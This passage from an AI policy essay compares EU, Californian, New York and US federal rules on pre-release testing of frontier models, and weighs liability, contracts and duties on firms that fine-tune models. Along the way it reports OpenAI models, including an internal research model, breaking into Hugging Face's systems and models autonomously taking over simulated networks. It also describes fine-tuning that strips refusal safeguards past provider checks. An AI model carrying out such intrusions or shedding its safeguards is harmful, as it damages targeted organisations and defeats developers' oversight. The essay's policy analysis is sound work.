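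A signatory may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model, and then assess it again. This goes further than a duty to test, because a signatory commits in advance to criteria for release. But the developer writes the criteria and judges its own model against them, so a lenient developer could set its tiers high.

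#### The report to the AI Office

The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report justifies the decision to proceed, describes the tests and their results, and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The examples let officials see what the testers counted as a success or failure. The developer must also state the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

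Unlike a drug regulator, the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. The developer may submit the full version up to 15 working days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and receives an interim report without delay. Developers must update the report when its reasoning no longer holds, and generally every six months for their most capable models.

#### Lighter treatment for similar models

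A developer doesn't have to repeat every step for a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier one. It can call the new model "similarly safe or safer" on a given risk if it foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen, the model scores no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks (apart from minor, harmless gains), and nothing else about the model suggests a material increase in risk. The developer can then skip the outside evaluators for that risk. If the model qualifies on every systemic risk, the developer can skip the six-monthly updates too.

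This avoids duplicated work, but the comparison's reliability depends on how well the reference model was assessed. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's full assessment, if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code (Kroet, 2025). By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several others are small firms whose models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter would not apply to them.

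Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories had no Chinese companies, and the September 2026 list had none of the large Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and called the rest "overreach", so at least one reluctant company found the severe-risk rules easier to accept than the rules on copyright and transparency.

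### When a model counts as released

The AI Act's term for release is "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer does this by offering access through a programming interface or cloud service, putting the model in a chatbot or mobile app, uploading the weights for download, or copying the model onto a customer's machines. Supplying a single downstream firm can be enough. If a European company was among the early outside users of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model may have been released for EU purposes before its public announcement on 7 April 2026.

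Suppose an American developer supplies its model to an American company, which uses it in summarising software sold to a hospital in Spain. The model reaches the EU market when the software does, and the developer has the provider's duties. If the developer has clearly forbidden use of the model in the EU, the Commission would treat the software company as the provider instead. If the model has systemic risk, the software company could then be responsible for the Article 55 evaluation even without access to the model's parameters, so it would probably have to choose another model.

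The guidelines also include models that a company uses for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service it provides to others or affect the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The question became more urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role". A duty to test before supplying customers would have come too late for that model. The Code's lighter tests during development offer some protection, but they depend on the developer choosing sensible times to run them.

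Changes after release raise a similar difficulty. The Commission treats a model as the same one throughout its life, however often its own developer retrains it. If a deliberate change seriously undermines the original safety justification, the Code requires a new full assessment before customers receive the updated version.

### California and New York

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it would have required developers to have safety protocols in place before training and to be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom then commissioned an expert group, whose *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed in September 2025.

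SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the law firm ZwillGen. This is ten times the EU's threshold. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators played. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, a catastrophe under the law means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from one of a few causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

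California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Internal use doesn't trigger the public report, but large developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally.

SB 53 does not specify which tests developers must run. A large developer must follow its published framework, including any tests it promises there, but it could promise weak ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend this flexibility in *Trust but Verify* (2026). They argue that AI changes too quickly for lawmakers to be confident in detailed rules, that the companies have much of the expertise, and that disclosure will produce evidence for better laws. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating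 the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right place to start.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as barring the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 with amendments that aligned it more closely with SB 53, as Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The signed version no longer included the ban on risky releases. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* lists the remaining requirements: published frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the remaining differences between the two laws minor but meaningful. For example, New York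 gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

### The federal framework

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

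The government's actions that month looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The government can therefore take a model off the market without having publicly explained which tests it must pass.

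| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP; others by designation | Above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only for large developers | Close to California's scope | The most advanced models; details withheld |
| Harms | Systemic risks, including four that every signatory to the Code must assess | Catastrophic risks: over 50 people hurt or $1 billion in damage | Close to California's definition | Details withheld |
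| Timing | Before release and throughout the model's life | Framework in advance; report at or before deployment | Close to California's timing | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| Are tests mandatory? | Yes | Only those in the developer's own framework; results disclosed | Mainly disclosure, as in California | Formally voluntary |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; enforcement began in August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Operating, with few public details |

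The state laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill in the House would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California legislators have proposed independent oversight of frontier developers, which would move the state closer to the EU's approach.

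### What happens to bias and unreliability

Critics of the narrow duty object that it leaves everyday harms untested at the point where a developer could fix them for every customer. One example is the gender bias that Rickman found in Gemma's summaries of care notes. The largest Gemma model of 2024 took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, by a common estimate that multiplies its 27 billion parameters by its 13 trillion training tokens and then by six. That is a fifth of the EU's threshold, so Google would have had no duty under Article 55 to look for the bias unless the Commission had designated the model. The California and New York laws would not require a test for it in a model of any size, because playing down a woman's care needs doesn't meet their definitions of a catastrophe.

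Supporters can reply that the EU's version covers more than weapons and cyberattacks. Samwald and colleagues list discriminatory bias, invented facts and unreliable performance as possible sources of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that developers must address. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Small models can be biased too, so a developer could reasonably conclude that ordinary gender bias doesn't qualify. Ansari cites a related complaint by another researcher, Carey, that the Act leaves private companies to define critical risks.

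A better reply is that others can find these harms, as Rickman did. The law can require firms that build or use products for sensitive purposes to check for these harms, and leave the upstream developer to look for the dangers nobody else will find.

That division of labour works only if the downstream rules are in place, and in the EU many of them aren't yet. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the EU has postponed its requirements for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Laws on discrimination and medical devices still apply. But for now the AI Act doesn't require the developer of a model like Gemma to test it for bias, and the Act's testing requirements for high-risk products built on such a model haven't taken effect.

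## The case for regulating uses, backed by liability and contracts

A third group wants the law to govern how people use AI, rather than require the developer of a model like Gemma to test it. Health regulators would set the rules for clinical software, and discrimination law would cover hiring tools. France, Germany and Italy took roughly this position in 2023. Supporters expect developers to test their models anyway, because customers will want evidence of safety and courts may make developers pay for injuries.

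### Why safety depends on the use

Safety engineers usually judge a whole system in the setting where people use it. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* describes safety as a whole-system property that is "inherently sensitive to its context". In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this idea to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology (then called AI Snake Oil).

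Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But such an email might only tell an employee that a deadline is close and the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails too. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses are better defences because they check the link.

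They make a similar argument about biological weapons and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. A propagandist doesn't need a model that lies, because true but misleading posts can do more damage. In research they cite, such posts had 50 times the effect of false ones on vaccine hesitancy. Somebody could ask a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading framing afterwards. Testing whether people can misuse a capable model will therefore predictably show that they can.

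Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so models should refuse to make them. Copyrighted text that a model has memorised is another exception. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images instead, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

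Their essay is mostly about misuse. They think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and they exclude people's reliance on flawed medical or legal advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. A wrong clinical summary is close to that excluded case, so the essay gives less support than its title suggests for leaving our hospital software entirely to downstream rules.

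Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers would look hard for misuse they can't fix. A developer that finds its model gives out dangerous information can train it to refuse and avoid bad publicity. But if tests show that criminals could assemble harmless-looking answers into an attack, the developer has no such remedy and would have to admit to knowingly releasing a hacking tool. It would do better commercially to "not find out in the first place". Narayanan and Kapoor want third parties to lead this testing and use it to warn defenders early. This is a good objection to a law that lets developers test their own models, but it could support one that requires independent testers.

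Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the setting where people use it. Choosing the right place takes skill, and O'Keefe thinks blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. His position is fairly close to that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who already accept that models should refuse some requests. They still disagree about how many problems should be handled in the model. Reciting phone numbers from training data looks like another such problem.

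### What the 2026 models changed

One of the essay's factual claims is out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor had worked with other researchers on a way to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that of existing models and other technology. They reported that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, specifically in automating the search for software flaws. This was reasonable in early 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute said in a statement that two years before Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared, the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" (Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability*).

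The Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, called Mythos Preview a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges and completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts, The Decoder reported in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In May 2026, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The original version had failed that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber also took over the whole corporate network in its best attempts, The Decoder reported.

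The first evaluation used networks without active defenders or security monitoring, so it doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded company. Mythos Preview is also a closed model, whereas the 2024 claim was about open ones. But Mythos Preview had also found flaws in real software, and more than 99% of them were still unpatched when Anthropic described this work. It would be very hard to argue that an open-weight model with the same skills added little risk.

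Anthropic's decision to publish its findings and hold the model back is also a counterexample to the idea that developers prefer not to know what tests would reveal. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* mentions cynics who see the company's warnings as marketing. If they are partly right, an alarming test result can be good for business, though a company that sells mainly to hospitals might not expect it to help. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues against relying only on a creator's internal judgement for such technology, and calls for independent auditing and compulsory disclosure of overall performance figures.

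The rest of the 2024 argument has held up better. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to fix it or exploit it, and Anthropic responded partly by choosing who could use the model. It also paid for defences outside the model. Its programme for partners such as Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation included $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, according to Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had also said testers should watch for the automation of a complex cyberattack.

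### How pressure could reach the developer

Suppose a health regulator required our summarising company to show that its summaries were reliable, but the law required nothing of the upstream developer. The company would probably ask the developer for test results. If the developer refused, the company could switch to a competitor that provided them. Rickman's comparison of Gemma with Llama 3 suggests that customers could sometimes choose a less biased model. The developer might respond by testing more, or it might tell customers to use the model at their own risk.

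Liability would add to this pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "least cost avoider" principle, under which the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. That is the summarising company if the fault lies in a misleading prompt, and probably the model's developer if the fault appears in every product built on the model. However, they think nobody yet understands how to allocate liability for misuse. As a start, they would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor for misuse and report it.

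### The new Product Liability Directive

The EU has gone further than this for physical injuries. In 2024 it replaced its 1985 rules on faulty products with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Products already on sale stay under the old rules. An old product counts as newly supplied if a company changes it substantially, for example through a software update. Older clinical software might therefore come under the new rules if a company replaces its retired model with a very different one.

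Liability under the Directive is strict, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product whether customers install it or use it through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

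The manufacturer of a component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. A general-purpose model inside clinical software looks like such a component, but a court may have to confirm this because the text mentions AI systems and not models. The summarising company would be liable for the whole product, including any defect in the model. An injured patient could claim the full amount from either company.

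The Directive gives the upstream developer two relevant defences. It can try to prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product, such as a bad prompt, or from the downstream firm's instructions. It can also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The second defence depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not on what the developer knew, so it fails if an ordinary test would have revealed the defect. This gives developers a reason to test even without an explicit duty. Member states may keep existing national rules that deny this defence, but any new ones must be proportionate, cover only specific types of product and serve the public interest.

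The rules exempt free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If the summarising company built its product on a model that a university had published for free, the company, not the university, would be liable for the model's defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a commercial developer that publishes weights free of charge, because free supply can still be commercial. The exemption also describes licences that let anyone run, study, change and share the software, so a developer could lose the exemption by forbidding harmful uses in its licence.

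Only people can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. Property that someone uses only for work doesn't count, nor does data used for work. Many of the harms in a broad evaluation are therefore outside the Directive:

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A wrong summary leads to a patient's injury | Yes, if the software was defective |
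| A model plays down women's care needs | Only if this leads to injury or other listed damage |
| A model reveals a patient's medical history | Not for the loss of privacy; data protection law may help |
| A hospital pays staff to correct bad summaries | No; the hospital has to rely on its contract |
| An AI agent breaks into a company's servers | No; the company needs another kind of claim |

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

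A second law, the AI Liability Directive proposed by the European Commission in 2022, would have filled some of these gaps by helping people bring claims under national laws that require proof of fault. In some cases, courts could have presumed that a company's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

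Members of the European Parliament debated reviving it on 22 October 2026. Soares (2026) reported in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the withdrawal on reluctant national governments and said that the AI Act and the revised product rules already covered some of the same ground. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, counters that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating its victims, and that victims still have trouble proving fault and cause, particularly when an AI system makes its own decisions. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, thinks the AI Act's rules are sufficient. But some of those rules aren't in force yet, and the Act doesn't give an injured patient a general right to compensation.

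### Negligence and the untested model

Without the second directive, claims outside the product rules depend mostly on national law, often the law of negligence. The victim must usually show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the harm. As Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, responsibility for a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the defendant took against them.

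A developer that released a model without testing it could be in a weak legal position, especially if its competitors test theirs. American courts sometimes apply Judge Learned Hand's rule of thumb that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. One broad test is estimated to cost roughly $41,500. If the test would have reduced the chance of a $50 million harm by one in a thousand, its expected benefit is $50,000, so skipping it would be negligent under this rule.

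The victim would still have to show that testing would have made a difference. Suppose a fault appears in one of every thousand answers. A test of 1,000 answers would have about a 63% chance of finding it, which is enough where courts ask only what is more likely than not. A test of 500 would have about a 39% chance, so a developer could argue that a reasonable test would probably have missed the fault. The result could therefore depend on how much testing the court thinks a careful developer would do. Without a legal standard, the parties would have to argue this through expert witnesses.

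Foreseeability is another obstacle. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who thinks many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the AI works. A developer may not foresee a particular mistake about one patient, but after the San Diego trial, it would have difficulty claiming that nobody could expect summaries to leave things out.

Each firm can also argue that it lacked relevant information. Reed and colleagues conclude that a firm bearing the whole burden would be liable for matters it neither knows about nor controls.

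### What contracts can add

Contracts can cover losses that the product rules do not. The summarising company could ask the upstream developer for a warranty, a promise about the model's quality or testing, or for an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses. A warranty that the developer had tested its model for omissions in medical summaries would work much like a private testing duty, and the company could claim damages if the promise was false. For high-risk systems, the AI Act separately requires written agreements with suppliers.

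The developer can use the contract to protect itself instead. It might supply the model without a warranty, limit the damages it will pay or forbid medical use. A ban on medical use costs the developer almost nothing and doesn't make the model safer. Such a ban closely resembles the exemption in the Council's draft of the AI Act.

Companies usually keep negotiated contracts confidential, so it is hard to establish how often customers obtain better terms. A large hospital group could threaten to buy elsewhere, but a start-up with one product probably has to accept the supplier's standard terms. A seller's size can matter even when the buyer is a business. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan's terms make the client bear the losses caused by the bank's AI agent. This is only indirect evidence about contracts for models, because JPMorgan is selling a finished agent, but it shows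 that a powerful seller may prefer to pass on a risk that it could reduce.

Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but a contract may still affect which company bears the cost. A firm that uses a small software supplier's component can agree not to reclaim compensation from the supplier. The Directive doesn't offer large suppliers the same option, so whether a major developer could enforce a similar term may depend on national law.

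### One wrong summary, two routes

Suppose a Spanish hospital buys our summarising software in 2027. A cardiologist describes the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as severe, but the software's summary lists it as moderate, as happened in the San Diego trial. A doctor who reads only the summary postpones an operation, and the patient suffers lasting heart damage.

The patient could sue the summarising company under the product rules, or a health insurer that had paid for treatment could take over the claim. The company might reply that it had told doctors to check the chart, but a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and the doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes. The company might have more success arguing that the summary is information, which the Directive doesn't treat as a product. The patient would answer that the defect was in the software that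 produced the summary.

If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its prompt and test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical difficulty makes the case excessively hard to prove, the court can also let the patient show only that a defect was likely and that it probably caused the injury. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

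The patient could also sue the upstream developer. Experts might run the same note through the model many times with a plainer prompt. If the model kept turning "severe" into "moderate", the fault would probably be in the model. If the error disappeared, the developer could blame the product's design. But this test requires the original model, which the developer may have retired by the time of the trial.

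Suppose the summarising company pays the patient the equivalent of $600,000 and tries to recover it from the developer. Their contract limits the developer's payments to one year's fees, or $80,000. If a court upholds the limit, the summarising company bears the other $520,000, even if the fault was entirely in the model. The hospital might separately claim its own costs from the summarising company under the contract between them.

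The limit could change the developer's decision about testing. Imagine a 1% chance that the model has a fault that will injure one patient at each of 50 customers, and a $41,500 test that would certainly find it:

| Developer's liability for each injury | Total if the fault exists | Expected cost without the test |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (limited by contract) | $4 million | $40,000 |
| $600,000 (full compensation) | $30 million | $300,000 |

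The test costs slightly more than it saves the developer when the limit applies, but it would save the developer far more than it costs if the limit were removed. Patients could get around the limit by suing the developer directly, but many would presumably sue the company whose name was on the software instead.

### Harms that are hard to trace

The process depends on the patient suspecting the software. Many patients won't know that their doctor read a summary, let alone which company's model wrote it. The Directive gives them three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally also expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for some injuries that are slow to emerge.

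Small harms to many people are even harder to address through liability. If a model slightly understates the needs of thousands of women, each may receive a little less care without noticing. Rickman found this kind of bias only by comparing many pairs of notes. Liability gives a developer little reason to look for it, because few of the people affected will sue.

Liability for an attack can also be hard to prove. Investigators may never learn which model the criminal used. Even if they do, the victim would have to show that the model was defective because it helped with a task that many security engineers do legitimately.

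A testing duty could make some of these claims easier to prove. Courts must presume a defect when a product doesn't meet mandatory safety rules that protect against the kind of damage the victim suffered. If a legal duty to test counted as such a rule, a developer that skipped the test would have to prove that its model wasn't defective. Required test records would also give victims specific evidence to request. People who prefer liability to regulation may therefore have reason to support at least a limited testing duty.

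### Harms too large to compensate

Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A developer worth $10 billion might have a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $50 million on tests that removed the risk, although the tests would be well worth the money to everyone else. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap, but only up to the amount insured, and insurers would need to know how dangerous the model was.

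Serious harm can also happen before there is a product, as it did when an internal OpenAI research model took part in the Hugging Face break-in. The new product rules don't compensate companies for such losses, and they exempt a manufacturer that proves it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, says that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies run experiments that can cause harm.

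OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI. These changes would help a victim like Hugging Face get compensation, but they wouldn't help much if the damage exceeded the developer's assets.

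Williams and colleagues similarly think that, for firms that modify models, voluntary guidance and clarifying how existing liability law applies would keep regulation narrow but may not be enough to control the risks. Soares reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, has proposed an international inspection system that combines liability with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market.

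## The case for duties on both model developers and those who modify models

Testing duties could also be divided so that each firm is responsible for what it controls and can repair. The developer of a general-purpose model would test the model it had trained, a firm that fine-tuned the model would test what the fine-tuning had changed, and a company selling clinical software would test the finished product on real notes.

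Williams and colleagues make the most detailed argument for covering modifiers. They worried that modifiers could defeat a law covering only upstream developers. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and another firm might then train it to stop refusing. Their term "downstream developer" is broader than "modifier" because it also includes firms that don't change the model's parameters but add scaffolding, meaning programs that organise the model's reasoning or let it act as an agent.

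### How a modification can raise risk

A modification can weaken a model's safeguards or make the model more capable, and either can happen by accident. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's interface to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past the checks meant to catch this. In another experiment they cite, fine-tuning on harmless datasets unintentionally weakened safeguards.

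Gains in ability can be just as unintended. A security firm might train a model to find software flaws in order to fix them, but the same skill would help an attacker. Williams and colleagues also draw on research by Davidson and others into improving models after their main training. Most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

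In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", so the argument relied more on experiments than on incidents. Cases may be scarce because it is hard to prove that a particular modification caused an injury, and because the press seldom reports whether a model had been modified. Modified versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion have made deepfakes more realistic, but it isn't clear how many of the deepfakes in the news came from modified models.

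### Three ways to regulate modification

A law could regulate modifiers directly, for example by requiring them to register, update the upstream developer's documentation, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a firm that had made a model more dangerous, without waiting for the upstream developer. But many modifiers are individuals or start-ups, and some lack the access they need to test a model properly or fix the problems they find. Williams and colleagues also foresee a shortage of experts if many more firms must write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting.

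The law could instead make upstream developers limit the risks from modification. They could test how much fine-tuning raises the risk, leave a safety margin for it, vet customers, or block large modifications, such as those using more than 10% of the original training compute. This approach keeps the number of regulated firms small, and several developers already take some of these measures. But it works badly for open-weight models, which developers can't control after release. Developers might also forbid modification, or keep customers' data for long periods to prove that they were monitoring how customers modified the model. A developer could also set up a subsidiary to do training that the law forbade the parent to do.

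The lightest option is voluntary guidance and clearer rules on how negligence law applies to modifiers. Guidance can serve as a trial run for later legislation, and courts may consult it when deciding what a careful firm would have done. A modifier's mistakes may be easier to foresee than an upstream developer's, because modifiers often work in a single field. But negligence law normally imposes liability only after somebody has been hurt, and Williams and colleagues doubt that enough modifiers would follow the guidance.

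They recommend starting with guidance for both developers and modifiers. Any law that makes upstream developers reduce risks should also make them consider how others might modify their models. Governments should meanwhile investigate whether modified models cause harm, and impose duties on a small group of modifiers if the lighter measures prove inadequate.

### Which modifiers a law should cover

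Covering everyone would be impractical. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for using and fine-tuning OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. Williams and colleagues want criteria that track risk, are easy to measure, are hard to game and don't catch too many firms. Each of the criteria they consider falls short somewhere:

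| What the law looks at | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The modifier | Revenue or number of employees | Easy to measure | Says little about risk |
| The modification | Compute used | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards |
| The modified model | New abilities, or a safety case that no longer holds | Closer to the actual risk | Known only after the change, and may need testing |
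| The original model | Training compute | Easy to measure if disclosed | Ignores what the modifier did |
| The upstream developer | Whether it permits large modifications | Easy to measure | Encourages developers to forbid them |

They therefore sketch a rule that combines several criteria. A modifier would have duties only if the law already covered the original model, and if the modifier either had knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had some other reason to think the modification might create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons might include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability in a dangerous field, or very heavy use of compute. The modifier would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it, for instance by restricting who could use the model.

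Our summarising company would probably have no duties under this rule. It fine-tunes its model on summaries that doctors have approved, so it isn't trying to weaken any safeguard and has little reason to think it has. If the fine-tuning did weaken one, the company might find out only by testing, which the rule wouldn't require. A duty to rerun the upstream developer's safety questions after fine-tuning would help. If the developer shared its questions, a rerun on the scale of China's test would cost an estimated $4,000. The company would still need a separate test on patients' notes to find missing transplant assessments.

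### Medicines, aircraft, chemicals and food

Williams and colleagues compare AI with four older industries, including medicine, where the original manufacturer runs the full trials. A company that sells a generic copy doesn't repeat them, but must show the regulator that its version is equivalent, with the same active ingredient, form and strength. A manufacturer that alters an approved medicine need only notify the regulator of small changes, but must get approval for major ones. By analogy, a modifier could show that its model still meets the original's safety benchmarks. However, a fine-tuned model, unlike a generic medicine, is supposed to differ from the original, so the modifier would have to show that the model had changed only in the intended way, which is much harder. Most AI models also have no approved original to serve as a baseline.

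Aviation comes closest to the idea that each firm tests what it changes. A manufacturer must prove that a new aircraft design is safe before it can obtain a type certificate. A firm that adds fuel-saving winglets needs a supplemental certificate, and must test both the winglets and their effect on the whole aircraft. A fundamental redesign may need a new type certificate. But engineers can calculate much of a winglet's effect on a wing, whereas nobody can reliably predict how training a model on medical summaries will change its answers about explosives. Aviation authorities also don't have to oversee hundreds of thousands of modified designs that anyone can download.

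EU law on chemicals that can be made into bombs, such as ammonium nitrate, focuses on their sale. Suppliers must report suspicious orders and verify that the buyer has a legitimate purpose. Testing the chemical again would add little, because its dangers are well known. An upstream developer could similarly vet firms that want to fine-tune its model, as long as the model stays on a server. Unlike a buyer of ammonium nitrate, who has only what the supplier delivered, a buyer who downloads the weights can copy them for any number of people.

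Food law divides responsibility for safety between supplier and manufacturer. In the United States, an approved additive has limits for safe use, and its maker must tell food manufacturers how to stay within them. EU food businesses must also know whom they bought from and sold to, so that regulators can trace a contaminated ingredient. A model developer could similarly publish limits on safe fine-tuning. But a food manufacturer can measure the concentration of an additive, while there is no equally reliable way to measure the danger of fine-tuning, since a small amount of data can remove a safeguard. Models are also harder to trace than ingredients when modifiers can combine several of them or hide where theirs came from.

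### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't specify when. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

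The formula used to estimate Gemma's compute also works here: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

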